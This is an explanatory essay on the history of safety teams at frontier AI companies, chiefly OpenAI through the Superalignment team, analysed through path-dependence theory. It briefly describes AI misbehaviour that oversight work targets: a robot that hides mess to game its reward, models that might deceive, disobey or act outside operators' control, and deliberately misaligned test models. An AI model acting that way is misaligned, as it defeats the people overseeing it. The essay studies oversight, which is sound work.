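# How Safety Teams at Frontier AI Companies Were Formed, Merged and Dissolved, and Whether Early Choices Constrained Later Oversight

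## Safety teams at AI companies and the meaning of path dependence

A safety team at an AI company is a standing group whose main job is to find, study or reduce harm from the company's own models, the large trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. People in the field call OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI frontier labs because they all train models at or near the current limit of capability. Since 2016 these companies have repeatedly created, renamed, merged and broken up their safety teams.

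Changes to safety teams matter because the companies that sell these models also do much of the checking. Outside testers usually see a model late, and often on terms the company sets. A company's oversight capacity is its ability to detect danger in its own models and act on what it finds. Some of the choices that shaped this capacity were made when the companies were small and nobody expected those choices to matter much. Economists and organisation scholars use the term path dependence for a process in which early events make some later options much harder to reach. Many writers use it loosely to mean only that history matters, but the stricter claim can be false in a given case.

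### What the teams do

Large AI developers usually have several safety teams that do different work, though news reports tend to refer to "the safety team" at a company.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They devise training methods, test models in situations where they might deceive or disobey, and study the numerical activity inside models to infer what they are computing. Much of this work has no bearing on products about to be released, and some of it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

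Dangerous-capability testers work to nearer deadlines. Before a launch, they try to find out whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it could act outside its operators' control. They compare the results with limits the company wrote down in advance. A safety framework is the published document that ties levels of capability to required tests and safeguards. OpenAI calls this kind of testing and planning "preparedness".

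Product-safety staff try to prevent misuse of models that are already on sale. They build filters, watch for fraud and child abuse material, and close accounts. Responsible-AI teams study fairness, privacy and social effects, such as whether a system that ranks job applicants discriminates against women. These teams mostly grew out of academic work on bias and corporate ethics programmes, and their members have sometimes disagreed sharply with alignment researchers about which harms deserve funding. Policy teams deal with governments and draft the company's public commitments. At some companies they also research how society should govern AI, while at others their work is closer to lobbying.

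One group may do two or three of these jobs, and a team's name is a poor guide to which ones it does. A headline that a company has disbanded its safety team may mean that it has ended long-range alignment research but kept the people who test each release, or the reverse.

### What gives a team power

A safety team can have an impressive name but lack the resources to change anything. The most obvious resource is staff, and their seniority matters as much as their number, since a junior tester is unlikely to win an argument with the head of a product. Computing power is nearly as important. Alignment experiments run on the same scarce chips that the product groups want, so someone has to ration them. OpenAI tried to settle this conflict in advance in 2023 by promising one team a fifth of its secured computing power.

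Testers who receive a finished model a few days before launch, with its filters already on, will miss problems that testers with earlier versions and several weeks would find. A safety team's reporting line, the chain of managers above it, determines who can overrule it. A team under the head of research can lose a dispute without the chief executive ever hearing of it.

Companies also differ in what they let a safety team do in release review, the procedure that can delay or stop a model's deployment. The team may offer advice, the rules may require its signature, or it may have real power to block a release. Even that power depends on whether the chief executive and the board respect it when blocking a release would hurt the company. Some companies also let their safety teams talk to outside researchers and regulators and publish findings, which remain available after the team no longer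 exists.

A company has to choose between two designs for its safety staff, and each has a drawback. A separate team has its own head, staff and budget, outside the groups that build models. This protects its judgement, but it may learn of a new model late. Embedded safety staff work inside a research or product group and see its work early, but they answer to a manager who wants to release models.

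A company makes its first decision about safety teams when it has perhaps fifty employees, and the reason may simply be who hired whom. The question of path dependence is whether that decision still constrains the company when it has several thousand.

### Keyboards and urns

The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian David (1985) asked why computer keyboards still use a layout from the 1870s. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and Sholes spent years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. The layout did not dominate the market at first. At the start of the 1880s the United States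 had little more than 5,000 machines with this layout, and rival designs soon appeared that had no typebars and used a more sensible keyboard.

Touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s, decided which keyboard layout would prevail because its inventors had adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Typists then had a reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, and offices had a reason to buy the one most typists knew. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option, although the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

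David named three causes. The first was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter's value depended on a supply of people trained on its layout. The second was economies of scale, because the whole system became cheaper for each user as more users joined it. The third was a near-irreversible investment in training. Retraining a typist was expensive, while refitting a machine had become cheap, so manufacturers adapted machines to people. David defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

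David likened the process to a game of chance known as a Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red next is 2/3. After that draw, the expected number of red balls is 2 + 2/3 out of four, which is again a share of 2/3. The expected share stays the same at every later step because, with R red balls among N, the expected share after the next draw is (R + R/N)/(N + 1), which simplifies to R/N. The expected long-run share of red is therefore 2/3. Under the same rules, it would have been 1/3 if the first ball had been blue.

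Early draws change the share of red far more than late ones. The first draw moves it from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while a red draw from an urn that already holds fifty balls of each colour moves it from 50 per cent to about 50.5. After a red first draw, the final share of red averages 2/3 across many possible histories, but blue still ends in the majority one time in four.

In this simple urn neither colour takes over completely. David pointed to a generalised version with unbounded increasing returns, in which one colour's share is certain to approach 100 per cent, though nobody can know beforehand which colour. Arthur (1989) put the idea in economic terms in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model each technology improves as more people adopt it, and chance events can lock the economy into one that is not necessarily the best. Newcomers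 arrive with different natural preferences, but after some point they all pick the same technology, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains.

### From markets to organisations

A company's structure might last for a simpler reason than those that apply to markets. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features from the time when they were founded. A later printing of the argument, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), starts from the observation that types of organisation have a history that determines part of their present structure. Scholars now call this imprinting.

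*Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) distinguishes imprinting from path dependence, though many treat them as one thing. For example, AcaWiki's *Building the iron cage*, a summary of a 1999 study of young firms by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, describes the influence of founding conditions as strong path dependence. Under the 2009 paper's distinction, an imprint is set at the founding and persists, while a path forms later through a process whose result nobody could have foreseen. If a laboratory's founders feared dangerous AI and the laboratory still spends heavily on safety, that is an imprint. Showing a path would require evidence of such a later process.

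Sydow and his co-authors divide the process into three phases. In the first, preformation, managers have real choice, though habits and culture already narrow it. The second, formation, begins when a decision sets off a self-reinforcing process in which one pattern of action brings growing benefits, people repeat it, and the alternatives become harder to reach. In the third, lock-in, the organisation keeps reproducing the pattern even when a better one is available. The triggering decision need not be small or random. In the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats, Sydow and his co-authors think the trigger was a deliberate deal between Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company behind VHS, and the Hollywood studios.

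The middle phase matters most, and Sydow and colleagues list four mechanisms that operate in it. Each is easy to imagine in an AI company.

- Coordination effects: the more people follow a rule, the more it pays each of them to follow it. Once every product group plans its launches around a two-week safety test, testers who ask for six weeks upset everybody's calendar.
- Complementarity effects: practices that fit together yield more than they would apart. Testing tools that plug into the training group's software make it costly to move the testers elsewhere.
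- Learning effects: repetition makes a task cheaper and better. A company with years of practice in testing for one danger may neglect another at which it would have to start as a beginner.
- Adaptive expectations: people want what they expect others to want. If ambitious researchers expect a safety post to be a dead end, they avoid it, and their absence helps to make it one.

Without such a mechanism, they argue, a claim of path dependence has to be rejected. This excludes a simple chain of events, in which A causes B, B causes C, and so on, because nothing in the chain makes one arrangement steadily harder to leave. The history of some safety teams closely resembles such a chain, with a resignation leading to a reorganisation, which leads to another resignation.

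Lock-in is also looser in an organisation than in a keyboard market. Sydow and colleagues describe it as a corridor that leaves some room for variation. Managers can order a change, and sometimes it works. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020), a restatement of their theory, adds that such paths are "more the exception than the rule". Anyone who finds them at every AI company is therefore probably using a looser definition.

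### How often lock-in does harm

The best-known sceptics, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, sort claims of path dependence into three degrees in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In the first, an early choice lasts and does no harm. In the second, people later regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. In the third, a better outcome was feasible with the knowledge available at the time, but nobody brought it about. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are very common, but they think almost nobody has shown a case of the third, which is the one that would trouble an economist.

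Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is easiest to follow through an example of Arthur's, which they reprint in *Path Dependence* (1998). The figures in it are the benefits an adopter gets from each of two technologies.

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

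The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. The second has even more reason to choose A, and eventually everyone does, although with a hundred users B would have given each of them 34 instead of 20. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that this holds only if nobody can foresee the later payoffs. Otherwise, anyone who can undo a bad lock-in stands to profit. An owner of B, for example, can pay early users to join and recover the money later, and can outbid the owner of A because B creates more wealth in the end. Adopters who expect many users will choose B even without being paid.

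Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the historical cases. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from August Dvorak's rival keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. They found that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, had supervised the study himself, and that other studies showed little or no advantage for his layout. In video recorders, Beta lost to VHS despite a two-year head start, because VHS tapes ran longer and customers wanted to record whole films.

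The sceptics have the stronger case on the keyboard, at least with regard to the Navy's figures. David's (2000) reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defends the concept more than the example. He objects that the definition of third-degree path dependence rules out real cases, because if everybody would gain from a move even after paying all its costs, rational people would already have moved. By lock-in he means only that a system has entered a state it cannot leave without an outside shock, and that state may be good, bad or indifferent. He argues that the cost of leaving should also be counted, since a different initial choice might have avoided it. Because people notice and patch their mistakes, he expects costly repairs to be more common than spectacular failures.

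In an earlier paper, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) saw no reason to put the burden of proof on those who doubt that things are close to the best possible. He also explained that economic historians call even a deliberate decision an accident if the people who made it gave little weight to the consequences that interest us now. A founder's decision to put the safety researchers under the head of research because they get along is an accident in this sense if the reporting line later determines who wins a dispute over a release.

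The sceptics' case depends on markets, where somebody can own the better alternative and sell it. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves concede that bad arrangements may last a long time where people cannot make such bargains. Teams inside an AI company cannot buy and sell reporting lines, but the chief executive can quickly redraw the organisation chart, so lock-in of the chart itself is unlikely. Any lock-in is more likely to involve things that an order cannot quickly restore, such as experienced people or the belief among staff that a safety objection will be heard.

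### Four signs and three rival explanations

This literature gives four signs to look for in the history of any safety team. The first is an early choice that could well have gone another way, made for reasons that had little to do with its later effect on oversight. Second, the choice must set off a self-reinforcing mechanism that can be named and traced in events. Third, the arrangement must persist after its original reason has gone, as QWERTY did after typebars stopped jamming. Fourth, there must be a feasible alternative that the company knew of, or could have known of, and did not take. If another company of similar size took it, that is good evidence that it was feasible.

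Three more ordinary explanations can produce much the same record. One is constant outside pressure. If competition and the need for investors' money push every company to ship faster, safety teams will lose ground everywhere, regardless of what anyone decided in 2016. In the urn, this would be like someone adding so many red balls that the first draw stopped mattering. Companies that began very differently should then end up alike, and their arrangements should change when the pressure does. Under path dependence, companies that face the same pressure should stay different.

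The second is dependence on one leader. A team may have computing power and leadership's attention because a particular founder or chief scientist wants it to, and lose both within months of that person's departure. If a successor of equal standing takes over and the team recovers, nothing was locked in. But if colleagues follow the leader out and their absence deters recruits, the departure has started the kind of feedback that path dependence requires, and the two explanations overlap.

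The third possible explanation is routine reorganisation. Technology companies often rearrange their staff, and a safety team may move for the same reasons as other teams. If so, its people, work and authority should survive under a new name, and safety teams should move roughly as often as other teams do. Outsiders can sometimes check whether the work survived, but they can almost never check how often other teams moved.

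### What outsiders can know

Almost everything public about these teams comes from people with a stake in the story. Anonymous employees supply many of the details in news reports. They may have witnessed the events, but readers cannot tell how much they saw or which side they took. Former staff who criticise a company under their own names are easier to judge, and some gave up money to speak, but they were also unhappy enough to leave. People who were happy when they left rarely write about it, and others kept quiet because OpenAI, for some years, had departing employees sign agreements not to disparage the company.

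Company statements are good evidence for names, dates and public commitments, but weak evidence for motives. A company that merges its safety team into a research group will say that safety is now everyone's job, whether the merger strengthened the work or ended it. Later facts are more useful: which staff stayed, whether the company kept publishing safety test results, and whether those results ever delayed a launch.

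The lack of reporting on stable safety teams is the hardest gap in the evidence to allow for. Reporters write long articles about teams that fall apart in public, but not about a team that has tested models competently for six years under the same manager. Counting reported break-ups is therefore a poor way to estimate how common they are. The gap is especially awkward for this question because path dependence is a claim about what stays the same.

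## OpenAI's first safety and policy teams and the departures of 2020

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. Elon Musk, one of its backers, co-chaired it with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Greg Brockman led engineering and Ilya Sutskever led research. The first safety group formed around Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who joined in mid-2016 from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group.

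### Safety researchers who also built the models

Just before his move, Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Three of the six worked at Google and only one, John Schulman, at OpenAI, so OpenAI's first safety agenda came largely from outside the organization. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may hide the mess instead of cleaning it. Its owner cannot check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. It must not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Researchers could study all five problems on the systems of 2016, which was a good reason for safety researchers to work alongside the people training those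 systems.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by OpenAI and Google's London laboratory DeepMind, addressed the shortage of feedback. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict the person's choices. The researchers assumed that the chance of someone preferring clip 1 is 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total scores. Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. The robot practises to raise its score, the person compares new clips, and the cycle repeats. After about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of human work, a one-legged simulated robot could do a backflip, which is very hard to specify by hand.

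Paul Christiano, the first author, later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Another author, Tom Brown, became the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Amodei rose from safety lead to research director and then vice president of research, and his website credits him with leading the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and nine colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as designers add parameters, data and computing power. Doubling the parameters, with enough data, cut the error by about 5 per cent. A laboratory could now estimate how much a bigger budget would reduce a model's error. The paper's ten authors included several of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff.

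By March 2019 OpenAI had around 100 employees in three areas, which it called capabilities, safety and policy. Jack Clark was policy director, and Amodei's sister Daniela worked across safety and policy. The policy staff contributed to the best-known release decision of the period, the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages until November. This was a kind of release review, though OpenAI had no published rule for it.

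The three areas overlapped at the top. A safety researcher worried about a language model could go to Amodei, a vice president who shared the worry and also directed the model's training. This solved the usual problem of an embedded team, whose manager mainly wants to ship. But it also put him in charge of both the models and much of the checking, and made the influence of safety work depend on how well he got on with Altman and Brockman.

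### The Charter and the money

Musk left the board in February 2018. His later lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission came to trial in 2026, and witnesses described his departure. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who stayed and eventually became chief futurist, told jurors about an all-hands meeting of 50 to 60 employees. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Achiam called Musk's plan to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) "reckless", and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and a colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Brockman testified, according to TechCentral.ie, that Musk saw no purpose in safety if the "sheep" insisted on it and the "wolves" did not.

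OpenAI's lawyers used this testimony to undermine Musk's reputation as a champion of AI safety, and Achiam acknowledged owning more than $10 million of OpenAI stock. The jury sided with Altman and the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it was not ruling on who had cared most about safety in 2018. The trophy suggests that an employee who objected to a founder on safety grounds could at the time expect praise from the head of research.

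Two months after that meeting, OpenAI published its Charter, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter committed OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Amodei had argued for this clause, according to Tech Brew's account of his private notes. It was meant to remove the motive for a reckless race, since a laboratory that plans to help the leader has less reason to cut corners to overtake it.

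The clause was a weak constraint because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of capability because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That commitment would be expensive, and the scaling results would soon make its cost easier to calculate.

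OpenAI could not pay its computing bill as a charity. Fortune (2019) noted that many corporate rivals had their own cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for server time, while Musk, the biggest initial donor, had reduced his commitment. In March, OpenAI (2019) announced that most of its staff would move to a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received nothing.

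At least one director, Amodei's brother-in-law Holden Karnofsky, thought the conversion plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, in an article that the newsletter writer Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. They also reported that notes from the time show Karnofsky voting against the plan, but that the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt closer investigation. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it supplied the minutes.

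On 22 July, OpenAI (2019) announced the larger deal, under which Microsoft would invest $1 billion, become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and be its preferred partner for commercialising some "pre-AGI technologies". Brockman, who wrote the announcement, said OpenAI preferred licensing because building a product would mean changing its focus. Less than a year later, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, paid access to its language models.

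Farrow and Marantz's account of the negotiations draws on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei kept. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to the first, which was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it. Altman told the reporters that he does not remember this.

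Altman said he did not recall the confrontation, but he did not deny that Microsoft had a veto. However, the notes are Amodei's own, he now runs a competitor, and OpenAI's public announcement did not mention mergers. If the provision read as Amodei describes it, OpenAI had given an investor the power to block a merger by June, after promising in March that it would merge even without a payout.

How much this damaged the Charter is less clear than his "eighty per cent" implies. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival and to assist it, but the word "merge" does not appear. Microsoft's veto under the merger provision would not have stopped OpenAI from halting its own project and sharing its research with a rival. But a full merger was the strongest form of the promise and the hardest to fake. The handling of the dispute may have mattered more to those involved than the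 clause did, since a safety lead who has to read a contract aloud to his chief executive will probably not rely on the next assurance.

OpenAI kept the Charter clause for years after the quarrel, and in 2023 it still cited the clause, along with the profit cap, as evidence that its structure encouraged good behaviour. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the commitment to step aside. OpenAI came closest to merging with a safety-minded rival in November 2023, just after its board had fired Altman. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about combining the two companies. Nobody invoked the Charter clause, and the talks quickly ended.

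### The departures

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project, which would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Altman thanked him and said he looked forward to working together. OpenAI also published Amodei's parting words to the staff, which were equally warm.

The new project became Anthropic. At least ten employees from across the laboratory joined it, including those who followed over the next few weeks. Daniela Amodei, Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell had worked on safety and policy. Chris Olah had led the research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Brown, Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann, Tom Henighan and Nicholas Joseph were mainly researchers and engineers, and the first four had all worked on GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, at least eight of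 whom soon joined Anthropic. Christiano also resigned, in January 2021, but he went on to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, so his departure should be counted separately.

The founders of Anthropic have generally said that they left OpenAI over safety. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, in a March 2026 investigation carried by To Vima, accepts safety as part of the reason but also describes a struggle over power and credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that she found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also personal slights and a long feud between Amodei and Brockman. Hvylya, which also summarised her report, says one of the fights was over the language-model project itself. There is a trace of the dispute about credit in OpenAI's farewell announcement, which thanked Amodei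 for "collaborating with the team" on GPT-2 and GPT-3, while his own website says he led it.

Both investigations report that Altman called the two Amodeis into a room and accused them of plotting against him. In Hagey's version, he accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. In Farrow and Marantz's, he accused them of planning a coup and said he had this on "good authority" from a senior executive. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior". The agreement between the two reports lends the account some support, though both may rely on the same few witnesses.

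Sutskever's testimony is awkward for the Amodeis' side because he had no wish to protect Altman. In 2023 he wrote the memo urging OpenAI's independent directors to act against him. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He thought these conditions were unfair and faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. But he said he did not know the conditions precisely, and admitted that other parts of his memo had relied on second-hand information.

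The dispute also predated the departures. Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review spent three days at OpenAI and conducted nearly three dozen interviews for a profile published in February 2020. She concluded that competitiveness and pressure for funding had eroded the company's founding ideals, in a passage that the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* reproduces. The complaint was therefore public ten months before Anthropic's founders had a company to promote. Musk responded to the profile by tweeting that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high", as Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* noted.

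Safety and ambition were hard to separate as motives at OpenAI in 2020. No rule gave the safety staff a say over releases, so their influence depended on who controlled research. Anyone who wanted a more cautious OpenAI had reason to want that control, as did anyone who simply wanted to be in charge.

### What left and what stayed

The clearest documented change was in the reporting line. In the same announcement, OpenAI made Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, to put "greater focus on the integration of research, product, and safety". Altman described safety as a key part of her job. The previous champion of safety, the vice president of research, had been sceptical of the company's commercial turn. Under the new arrangement, one executive oversaw safety, products and partnerships, including the one with Microsoft. No public record from early 2021 shows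 Murati overruling a safety objection, so any claim that the change made a launch less safe is conjecture.

OpenAI rebuilt its alignment team quickly. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences while at DeepMind, joined in January 2021 to lead it. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe, who had already used the technique to train models that summarise text, stayed. Early in 2022 this group published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons of its answers. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike and Sutskever began leading the Superalignment team together in 2023.

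Policy research also continued. Miles Brundage recounts in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he started as a research scientist on the policy team and became head of policy research. OpenAI had been cautious in releasing GPT-2, and it was cautious with GPT-3 in a different way, keeping the model on its own servers, where it could cut off customers who misused it. This was good for both safety and business, which may be why the practice lasted.

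Other losses were harder to replace. Olah took his interpretability programme to Anthropic. Karnofsky, whose wife Daniela Amodei now helped run that competitor, left OpenAI's board in 2021. He was the only director reported to have opposed the capped-profit plan. But Helen Toner, a policy researcher who would vote to dismiss Altman in 2023, joined the board the same year Karnofsky left, so it is hard to argue that his exit left the board unwilling to challenge Altman.

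The staff may also have lost some bargaining power. Farrow and Marantz describe an earlier scheme, the "countries plan", in which OpenAI would have had governments compete to fund it. Page Hedley, then a policy and ethics adviser, was aghast. Executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting, and Hedley thought the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman maintains that he never meant the plan seriously. If Hedley is right, the threat of resignation was one of the few checks that safety-minded employees had, and the most senior of them gave it up when they left in 2020. On the other hand, a second walkout would have hurt OpenAI badly, which could have made the remaining staff harder to ignore, and nobody has produced evidence that settles the question.

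Alignment research at OpenAI recovered quickly after the departures, which counts against the idea that they locked the company into neglecting it. Learning from human preferences, a technique that survived the departures, is a better candidate for path dependence because its success was self-reinforcing. It began as a safety project and turned out to make language models much more pleasant to use. Each success gave OpenAI a commercial reason to fund more of it and gave researchers a reason to work on it. Alignment research without such a commercial benefit had to compete for the same chips on its promise alone, and the vice president most likely to support it had just left.

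## The Superalignment team at OpenAI, 2023–2024

In the spring of 2023, Altman wanted to fund research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and first talked about endowing a prize. Over several meetings he dropped that idea and argued for a team inside OpenAI, according to the New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz that Zvi quotes. OpenAI would have had difficulty taking back an endowed prize, but the researchers competing for it might never have had access to an unreleased model. An in-house team could use the company's chips to work on its newest models for as long as executives allowed.

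### A plan to automate the research

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Sutskever, the chief scientist, would lead it with Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. Most of Leike's existing team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

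Learning from human preferences, the technique that had worked on chatbots, depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can do that reliably for a system much smarter than they are. A programmer comparing two versions of a huge program, for example, might prefer the one whose flaw is better hidden. Sutskever and Leike proposed to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then give it vast amounts of computing power to do much of the remaining work.

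They would train this system with the help of other AI systems, which could point out errors that human judges miss. They would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. To succeed, they would also have to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers, with evidence, that the problem was solved. That is a demanding standard for a project due to finish by mid-2027, the date Leike gave on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

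The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023. Nobody could yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so the researchers used a small model in place of human supervisors. They trained a GPT-2-level model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the incorrect ones. If GPT-4 had only imitated the smaller model, it would have done no better than that model.

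The researchers measured the gap between the teacher's score and GPT-4's score when trained on correct labels, then calculated how much of that gap GPT-4 closed when trained on the teacher's labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60, and GPT-4 scored 90 with correct labels and 81 with the teacher's, GPT-4 would have closed 21 of the 30 points, or 70 per cent. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 once the researchers changed the training to let it keep its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the task closest to how companies align their products.

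According to a source in Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the result was encouraging but preliminary, and a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. In the same month, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, so choosing an in-house team did not rule out funding outside research.

### Sutskever and the board crisis

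When OpenAI announced the team, its more powerful leader, Sutskever, was already working against Altman, the chief executive, whose goodwill the project depended on. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before November 2023 and had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

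Sutskever's worry about Altman was partly about safety. Fortune (2025), citing an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic, quotes him as saying that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI". Murati, by then chief technology officer, also told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Despite her doubts about Altman, she later took part in refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

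On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and delivered the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part, and Altman returned within five days. Sutskever and two other directors who had voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?* quotes a statement in which Altman said he hoped to continue their working relationship and that they were discussing how Sutskever could keep working at OpenAI.

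Some reports said Sutskever was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving and played no part in directing it. Leike had to argue for the team's budget without the only colleague who, in these sources' view, had enough standing to win.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had worried about the company's culture before the crisis, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that the removal of safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He admitted that he had not seen what happened behind the scenes.

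Leike's relations with Altman also suffered. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, a plan many employees had not heard of. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved the effort, according to New Yorker passages quoted by Zvi.

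### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI worded its pledge of computing power, or compute, in two ways in the July 2023 announcement. In the opening lines, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same share of that compute "over the next four years" to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" for that problem but expected many teams to contribute.

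The pledge was for 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount was fixed, and it became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI's compute grew. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 units over the next four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2 per cent of the compute used.

Many people thought OpenAI had promised much more. In August 2023 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, told listeners that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources". In the illustration, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would be 200 units, ten times the actual pledge. Leike thought the amount generous, and tweeted that 20 per cent was "not a small amount".

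Even the smaller promise had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, and listed several possible meanings. The calculations below apply the same invented numbers to each meaning.

| Possible meaning | Units in first year | Units over four years | Share of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the secured compute every year | 20 | 80 | 8% |
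| 5% every year | 5 | 20 | 2% |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 1 | 20 | 2% |

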